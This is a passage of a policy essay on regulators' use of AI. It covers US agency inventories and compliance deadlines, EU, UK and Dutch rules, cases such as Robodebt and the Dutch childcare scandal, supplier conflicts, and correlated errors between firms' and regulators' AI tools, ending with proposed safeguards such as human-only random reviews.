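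The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", as the watchdog put it, quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Detecting fraud in government services is on OMB's list, so the watchdog seems to have the better argument. The pilot was also missing from the agency's public inventory. The agency accepted all six of the watchdog's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

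### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the AI. In an analysis published that month, Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories, and more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information on managing risk. The agencies may have done the work without recording it.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared updates that some agencies published around the deadline with their earlier statements. Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for its 90 active high-impact uses and withdrew four others from operation. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent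 review.

The Department of Energy instead reclassified two deployed AI uses as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update when FedScoop checked.

Agencies hardly used waivers. The only one FedScoop described was for an Energy Department document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact, so it should not have needed one. Reclassifying a tool is probably easier than defending a waiver every year.

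The inventories have a firmer legal basis than the minimum practices. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites an act of Congress, the Advancing American AI Act, as one source of the duty to report. Even so, the Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, and its officials told GAO they could not work out why it had not published one earlier.

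Enforcement tools are also among the tools an agency is most likely to keep from the public. Of the 126 uses on the IRS's internal list in June 2025, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). The other 61 match the number in the public inventory the Treasury released in January 2026. FedScoop searched the inventory's IRS entries for "enforcement" and "collections" and found nothing, as it reported in *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The IRS could list an audit model and state whether the model had passed its tests without revealing how it picks returns.

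### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk. They include public authorities' use of AI to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also covers many uses in policing, migration and the courts.

A model that scores benefit claimants so that officials can stop or reclaim payments would probably be high-risk. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do preparatory work for an official, but not systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. An agency therefore couldn't use the American argument that the model only ranks people and an official decides.

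The Act's preamble says that AI used by tax and customs authorities for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI, and no other item on the high-risk list covers ordinary tax audits. A model for investigating tax crimes could still be high-risk. The Dutch childcare model was run by a tax authority, but it would probably have counted as high-risk because it helped to control a benefit, whereas a model that the same authority used to pick income tax returns for audit would not.

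The best argument for this exception is that an ordinary audit is not a criminal accusation, and taxpayers can already appeal the result. Tax authorities also have to select returns somehow, and extra duties could push them back to cruder methods. But an unjustified audit causes a person much the same trouble whether a tax refund or a benefit is at stake. The racial gap in American audits shows that a selection model can treat groups very differently even when its use isn't called law enforcement. The Act also largely leaves out models that choose firms for inspection, since most of its high-risk list concerns effects on individuals.

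For a high-risk system, the developer must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. If an agency builds its own system, these duties fall on the agency. A public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use and register it in an EU database, although entries on policing and migration go into a non-public part. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, assign trained people to oversee it and tell those affected that it is in use. Those affected can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

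None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were not ready, so developers could not know exactly what compliance required. That was a real problem, but the delay gives agencies another 16 months to start using models without the checks. The 2024 Act had already given public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

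### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people, but not companies, a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule covers simple formulas as well as AI, so it would have applied to a scheme like Robodebt in Europe.

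An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign off on each score. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, but the company withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and so couldn't explain it, while SCHUFA, which did know, wouldn't have to.

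For a regulator, the ruling suggests that the score's influence in practice matters, regardless of who signs the letter. If officials follow the score almost every time, it may count as the decision. But the case concerned a score that one company sold to another, and courts have not settled how far the ruling applies within a single agency. It is also unclear whether being picked for a check is a significant enough effect. A letter asking for receipts might not be. Selection by the Dutch childcare model was more serious because it delayed payments to new applicants.

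Article 22 also lets national law authorise automated decisions if there are suitable safeguards. German tax law shows what such safeguards can look like. It lets the tax authorities use automated risk management but requires them to pick enough cases at random for officials to examine fully, let officials choose further cases themselves, and regularly review whether the system works. The details stay secret where publishing them could undermine fair taxation. This is a better compromise than OMB's, because M-25-21 does not require a random sample.

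### Britain's records and the Dutch register

A British regulator that wants to use the same model must first assess the privacy risks if they are likely to be high. Under the Equality Act 2010, it must also consider how the model could affect people of different races and sexes, and other protected groups. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of Article 22. Agencies can now make more kinds of decisions automatically if people can learn about the decision, challenge it and ask for a person to review it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

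Since 2024, government policy has also required central departments to publish an algorithmic transparency record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record covers what the tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and its risks. Departments can withhold information on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law, for example if publishing it would help people commit fraud. The requirement is not statutory, so a department that publishes nothing faces no fine.

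Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that they would be mandatory. Important tools were missing, including a welfare department model that flags claims for benefit advances as possible fraud. The department's own analysis found significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this in late 2024 because a campaign group made a freedom of information request, as the tax adviser had to do to find out about HMRC's letters.

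The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. It covers rule-based algorithms as well as AI, which is an advantage over the American inventory. But registration was voluntary, and when the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 public bodies in 2024, they reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5% were in the register. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. A government could repeat such a survey every year to see what its register leaves out.

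### Who can stop an unlawful tool

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Must stop a high-impact use that lacks the minimum practices | Must suspend a high-risk system that endangers people's rights, once the duties apply | Can withdraw a tool at any time |
| Auditors | Can only recommend | Can generally only recommend | Can only recommend |
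| Data protection authority | None for the federal government | Can ban the processing of personal data | Can order an agency to stop processing personal data |
| Courts | Can act if a tool breaks a law or the Constitution, but not to enforce the memorandum | Can enforce the GDPR and human rights law | Can rule a tool unlawful |

In the United States, most of the responsibility falls on the agency. At the IRS, a board of its own officials makes the final decision on whether a tool is high-impact, though only the Treasury's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. OMB can ask agencies for their records, but the memorandum sets no penalty, and a footnote says it does not create rights for the public.

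Auditors can reveal a problem without being able to fix it. By December 2025 the IRS had carried out two of the 16 recommendations in three earlier GAO reports on IRS audits and estimates of unpaid tax. *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025) reports that by September 2025 Veterans Affairs had not made the corrections to its AI inventory that GAO recommended in 2023.

American courts can intervene when an agency relies on a tool to take something from people. In 2016 a federal court ordered Idaho to fix a formula that set care budgets for disabled people, because the state's process was unfair. But courts usually leave agencies wide discretion over whom to investigate, so someone who objects only to being selected has a weak case.

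In February 2020 a Dutch court ended SyRI, a system that combined data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system's workings were kept secret to protect the tool, so nobody outside the government could check them.

The threat of a judgment can be enough to make a government drop a tool, as it was with Robodebt. Britain's Home Office used an algorithm that graded visa applications by risk, partly on the basis of nationality. Campaigners took it to court, and in August 2020 it dropped the tool before the hearing. That same month the Court of Appeal ruled, without needing proof that the software was biased, that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check for bias.

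Courts and auditors need records to review an agency's use of AI, and in the United States those records may not be kept. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. An output can become one if the agency relies on it in a decision, but staff may destroy some short-lived records once they no longer need them. An agency might therefore keep the scores of the people it investigated but discard those of the people it passed over, and an auditor would need both to tell whether the selection was fair. The EU's AI Act will require agencies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. This is better, but six months may still be too short, since Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years before anyone stopped it.

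## Can a regulator that relies on AI still limit others' reliance?

The table compares the main cases. The last column shows how many years the agency used a tool or formula before dropping or replacing it.

| Case | Task delegated | Who decides | Published evidence of accuracy | Who found the errors | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: Elsa | Finding and summarising documents | Reviewers and their managers | None for Elsa itself | Staff, some of whom told journalists | Unknown |
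| FDA: one-day inspections | Identifying low-risk sites | Investigators, once they are on site | About 46 visits, with no comparison group | No errors reported | Unknown |
| ECB: Heimdall and other tools | Translating, searching and flagging | Supervisors | None, only time savings | Banks, which complain in private | Unknown |
| IRS: tax credit audits | Choosing returns to audit | Software chooses, officials decide the outcome | Random audits and outside auditors' reports | Academics working with government economists, and GAO | 15 years for a scoring fault; the racial gap is only partly addressed |
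| Australia: Robodebt | Calculating debts | The formula, unless the person disproved the debt | None; experts knew averaging failed for irregular pay | Government lawyers before it began, then recipients and tribunal members | More than four years |
| Netherlands: childcare benefit | Choosing applications to check | Officials | Analyses published after the model's last run | Childcare businesses, the data protection authority and journalists | More than six years |

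People outside the team that ran the tool, or insiders whose managers overruled them, found most of the errors that lasted for years. Elsa is an exception so far, because its users noticed within weeks that it had invented studies.

Agencies did not always correct an error when they found it. In Australia, government lawyers doubted income averaging, but the government kept using it for about five more years. The IRS acted faster. After confirming a racial gap in its audits, it cut the relevant audits in the next fiscal year. Its random audits had helped researchers trace the cause of the gap, whereas the Dutch benefits office had no random sample to test its model against.

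In the American, Australian and Dutch enforcement cases, people could also lose money if they did not answer a letter. The agency recorded the result as a debt, a correction or a stopped benefit, which made its tools look more accurate than they were. This had little to do with how advanced the software was.

The table can't show how often regulators' AI goes wrong. Robodebt and the Dutch case are well known because they became scandals, while Elsa and the inspection pilot are too new for an error to have lasted six years.

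### Can staff still judge for themselves?

Lawyers in Australia's Department of Social Services and Sandra Palmen in the Dutch benefits office noticed the problem and gave sound advice, but their superiors did not follow it. This suggests that relying on a tool had not destroyed officials' judgement. The cases show that a regulator can fail even when it has the skill it needs.

The Australian and Dutch cases are weaker evidence about newer tools, because neither the Australian formula nor the Dutch model did the lawyers' own work, so the lawyers had no reason to get out of practice. Elsa, by contrast, summarises the kind of document that drug reviewers learn their job by reading. Studies of deskilling among endoscopists have had conflicting results, and nobody seems to have measured the effect at a regulator, so the worry that reviewers will lose skills is reasonable but unproven. Staff cuts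 have certainly removed expertise from the FDA and the IRS, and AI could make that loss harder to notice, because the agency may keep producing reviews at the same rate.

Supporters of AI in government reply that using it teaches a regulator what to ask. The ECB is the best example. Machado told banks to keep tested alternatives for critical services and make sure they can explain their models, and ECB staff face the same problems with their own tools.

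The FDA's history weakens this reply, because it suggests that a regulator can learn a lot about AI by examining other organizations' systems. The agency published its draft guidance on companies' AI models five months before it launched Elsa, having already received hundreds of submissions with AI components. Reading those submissions probably taught it more about what to ask companies than a chat assistant would have.

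A regulator also seems to learn little from using AI unless it measures the results. The Dutch benefits office and the IRS each used a selection model for years without properly measuring how well it worked.

### Demanding what the agency does not do

A regulator's legal power to impose a rule does not depend on its own habits. The FDA told Purolea that a person must clear the output of the company's AI agents, but it has published no evidence of how well its own staff check Elsa. Purolea could call that hypocrisy, but it couldn't use it as a defence, because the regulations it broke bind drug makers and would apply even if FDA reviewers accepted everything Elsa wrote.

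This reply works well for binding rules and less well for advice. The FDA's draft guidance on AI models contains only recommendations, and companies will discuss with the agency how much testing each model needs. A company could reasonably ask why it should report results on independent data when the FDA has released none for Elsa. An agency could respond by showing good results, but may find it harder to insist if it has none. This is a prediction, since none of the cases includes a company that won an argument this way.

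The effect on the agency's own standards may be more serious. Officials who approve AI summaries all day under time pressure may come to see quick approval as adequate oversight and accept the same from the firms they regulate. Nobody has tested this either. Such a shift would be easy to miss because the written rules would stay the same.

Robodebt shows the risk of relying too much on formal legal power. The department kept averaging incomes unlawfully until a court was about to rule. Legal limits on an agency, like the limits it sets for others, depend on someone being willing and able to enforce them.

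### Buying from the companies it polices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating two of the largest AI suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and has subpoenaed both. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

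The FTC also uses AI, but its public descriptions don't establish whether it uses these companies' products. In *Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-25-21*, Gray (2025) wrote as the agency's chief AI officer that all its AI tools were licensed commercial software or belonged to contractors. The plan doesn't name any suppliers, and neither does the download page for the FTC's 2025 inventory of AI uses. The inventory itself might, since agencies usually list their suppliers there.

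A regulator could plausibly have some connection to an AI developer. Across the government, 102 of the uses reported for 2025 ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, and Claude appeared 25 times, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so an agency can depend on OpenAI without signing a contract with it.

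If the FTC uses either company's models, the most immediate risk is to confidentiality. An investigator who asked Claude to sort documents about Anthropic would be putting part of the case into a system Anthropic built. FTC policy forbids staff to enter nonpublic data into models that may train on it. That keeps the case file out of training data, but the agency would also need contracts or separate servers to prevent the company from reading the queries.

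Dependence could also make an agency reluctant to offend a supplier. The FDA's move away from Claude gives some idea of how disruptive switching can be. Before the move, one anonymous employee estimated in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* that it would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", because the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts and use the model. But Gemini was already available inside Elsa, and the department also kept ChatGPT, as a spokesperson confirmed in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. The FDA lost some know-how but could keep working, and an agency with a second supplier is much freer to act against the first.

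The FTC's investigation is evidence that governments will police their suppliers. In Anthropic's case, the more obvious danger has been that the government would use its power as a customer to punish a company. In March 2026, a federal court paused the president's order to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of federal purchasing, restored the company's products. A judge later ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

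Anthropic has warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. The evidence is thin, because the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and sent demands for testimony to people at other AI companies. But whatever software the FTC's staff use, companies and the public will judge the investigation partly by whether the agency looks independent of the government's quarrel with Anthropic.

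### When both sides' AI misses the same defects

A regulator's check is most useful for catching what the firm missed. Suppose a firm's AI misses 10% of the defects in its applications and the regulator's AI also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1% of defects (0.1 × 0.1).

But two models that learned from similar text may make errors on the same passages. The correlation between their errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If one tool misses a share a, the other misses a share b, and the correlation is r, the share that both miss is ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). If each tool misses 10% and the correlation is 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

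Out of 1,000 defects, the company's AI misses 100. The regulator's AI would catch 90 of those if the two tools' errors were independent, but with the correlation it catches only 36, so 64 defects get past both tools instead of 10.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for leading models, at least on general tests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases where the researchers had a trusted label. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

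Choosing a different supplier did not help much. In the same tests, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models barely changed when the researchers used smaller models' results to adjust for how hard each case was, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain all of the correlation.

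*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar pattern among more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not correlations and can't be used in the formula above.

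More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, the firm's AI and the regulator's should both make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may get past both.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if it matched their own. A regulator's AI could make the same mistake when reading an application that another AI wrote, for example by accepting a plausible but wrong interpretation of a trial result.

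Asking several models and taking a vote may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine in ten of those the vote got wrong. A regulator could therefore send cases to a person when models disagree, instead of accepting the majority's answer. But models might also disagree often when the majority is right, and reviewing those cases would take staff time.

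Using a different type of AI may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, another kind of AI judge, made correlated errors. Some of that correlation may come from disagreement among the human raters whose scores served as the right answers.

The highest figures come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate the danger for regulators. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so careful human forecasters would also have highly correlated errors. A missing test result in a drug application is different because the evidence is already there to find.

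None of these studies used drug applications or bank files. A tool that searches the regulator's confidential records, or checks figures with ordinary code, may well make different mistakes from a company's chatbot. But the studies give regulators good reason to measure how often the two make the same mistakes before assuming that this is rare.

They also show that the most accurate tool isn't always the best second check. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The table applies the formula to a company whose AI misses 10% of defects.

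| Share the regulator's AI misses | Correlation with the company's AI | Missed by both, per 1,000 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 64 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 44 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 28 |
| 34% | 0.07 | 44 |

A tool that misses a third of all defects, but whose errors are nearly independent of the company's, lets through as many as one that misses only 5% but tends to miss the same defects as the company. The small models in the study were wrong about a third of the time, so the last row is plausible. Such a model would also raise many more false alarms, and a regulator wouldn't want it as its only tool, but it could be useful as a second check alongside a better one.

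### Separate staff and outside checks

A regulator might protect its judgement by separating the officials who use AI on individual cases from those who write the rules for firms' AI. The rule-makers would then have less reason to defend the agency's own tools.

Australia had a version of this arrangement, since one department ran Robodebt and another was responsible for welfare policy. The separation helped, because the policy department's lawyers gave correct advice about a scheme they would not have to run. But the advice never reached Cabinet, and the policy department itself later defended the scheme. Separate staff can give good second opinions, but they can't protect anyone if they can't stop a tool or if they later side with the agency.

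According to Gray's plan, the FTC's technology offices consult a board on AI tools, and the board includes members from the bureaus of consumer protection and competition. Their expertise should help the agency buy better tools, but their place on the board also gives bureaus that may bring cases against AI companies a part in choosing those companies' products. The FTC could ask these members to step aside when a supplier is under investigation.

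Separation also keeps the people who write the rules from gaining experience with AI, which they need if using it teaches officials what to ask. Moving staff between the two jobs every few years would be a reasonable compromise.

The other reply is that an agency doesn't need to be fully independent if courts, auditors and the press are. They have a better record than any agency's internal controls. The Federal Court case helped end income averaging, Dutch journalists made the childcare affair a national issue, and GAO found a serious fault in how the IRS scored returns. But these outside checks also fail. The highest Dutch court for benefit disputes upheld the harsh reading of the law for years, Australia's Ombudsman cleared Robodebt, and most auditors can only recommend changes.

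Courts and journalists also depend heavily on people who know something has gone wrong. A parent who loses a benefit knows it at once, but when a regulator's AI misses a side effect or rates a dirty factory as safe, nobody has a reason to complain until patients get sick. Even then, patients may not link their illness to a tool at the FDA.

Most of the lasting errors in these cases were false accusations or unfair selection. The fault in the IRS's scoring is an exception, because it could rank a worse tax return below a better one and so let errors through. GAO found the fault by examining how the model worked, without waiting for a complaint.

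Outside bodies can therefore supply much of the independence that an enforcement agency lacks, but much less of it for review and inspection. If the firm's AI and the regulator's AI share a blind spot, both can miss the same defect. To catch such defects, the regulator has to either find them itself or let auditors examine its tools and files.

### What would preserve independence

The most useful safeguard is probably a random sample of reviews done entirely by people. A reviewer would read the original documents and reach a judgement before seeing any AI output, and the agency would then compare that judgement with the AI's. This can reveal defects that both the company's AI and the regulator's missed, which comparing the two AIs can't do. The IRS's random audits are the closest existing example. A full drug review would be expensive to repeat, but the FDA could sample one part of an application,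 such as the side effects in a single trial.

A regulator could also test for shared blind spots directly. It could plant 200 defects in practice files and run them through its own AI and through the tools that companies commonly use. If the regulator's AI and a company's tool each miss 10% of the defects independently, they should both miss about two of the same ones. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, that number rises to about 13. Many shared misses would be a clear reason to change tools, but a low number would not be conclusive, because planted defects may be easier to find than real ones.

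Regulators should choose models that make different mistakes from those the firms use, and the evidence suggests that buying from a different company doesn't guarantee this. They first need to know which models firms use. They could ask firms to state in each application which models they used to write or check it.

This conflicts somewhat with openness about the regulator's own tools. If companies can get the same model, they can use it to test and revise their applications, and the number of defects both sides miss in the earlier example would approach 100 out of 1,000. A regulator could publish its error rates and describe its main tool, but keep the model it uses for random second checks confidential.

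Supplier conflicts need simpler rules. An agency should publish who supplies its AI, including the developer of any model built into another firm's product. Staff investigating a company should not use that company's models on the case. The agency should also keep a second supplier's model tested and ready, which would have made the FDA's switch less risky.

Finally, a regulator could occasionally turn its AI off. One office might work without it for a week while managers record which tasks take longer and which nobody can do any more. This is the most direct test of whether staff can still reach a judgement without the tool, and it would also show whether the agency has enough people left to act on that judgement.

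All of these measures take staff time, which agencies adopt AI to save. When a backlog grows, managers will be tempted to cut the human-only reviews first, much as the disempowerment argument predicts. A legal minimum like the one in German tax law would make those cuts harder, and could also apply to regulators that review drugs or inspect factories.
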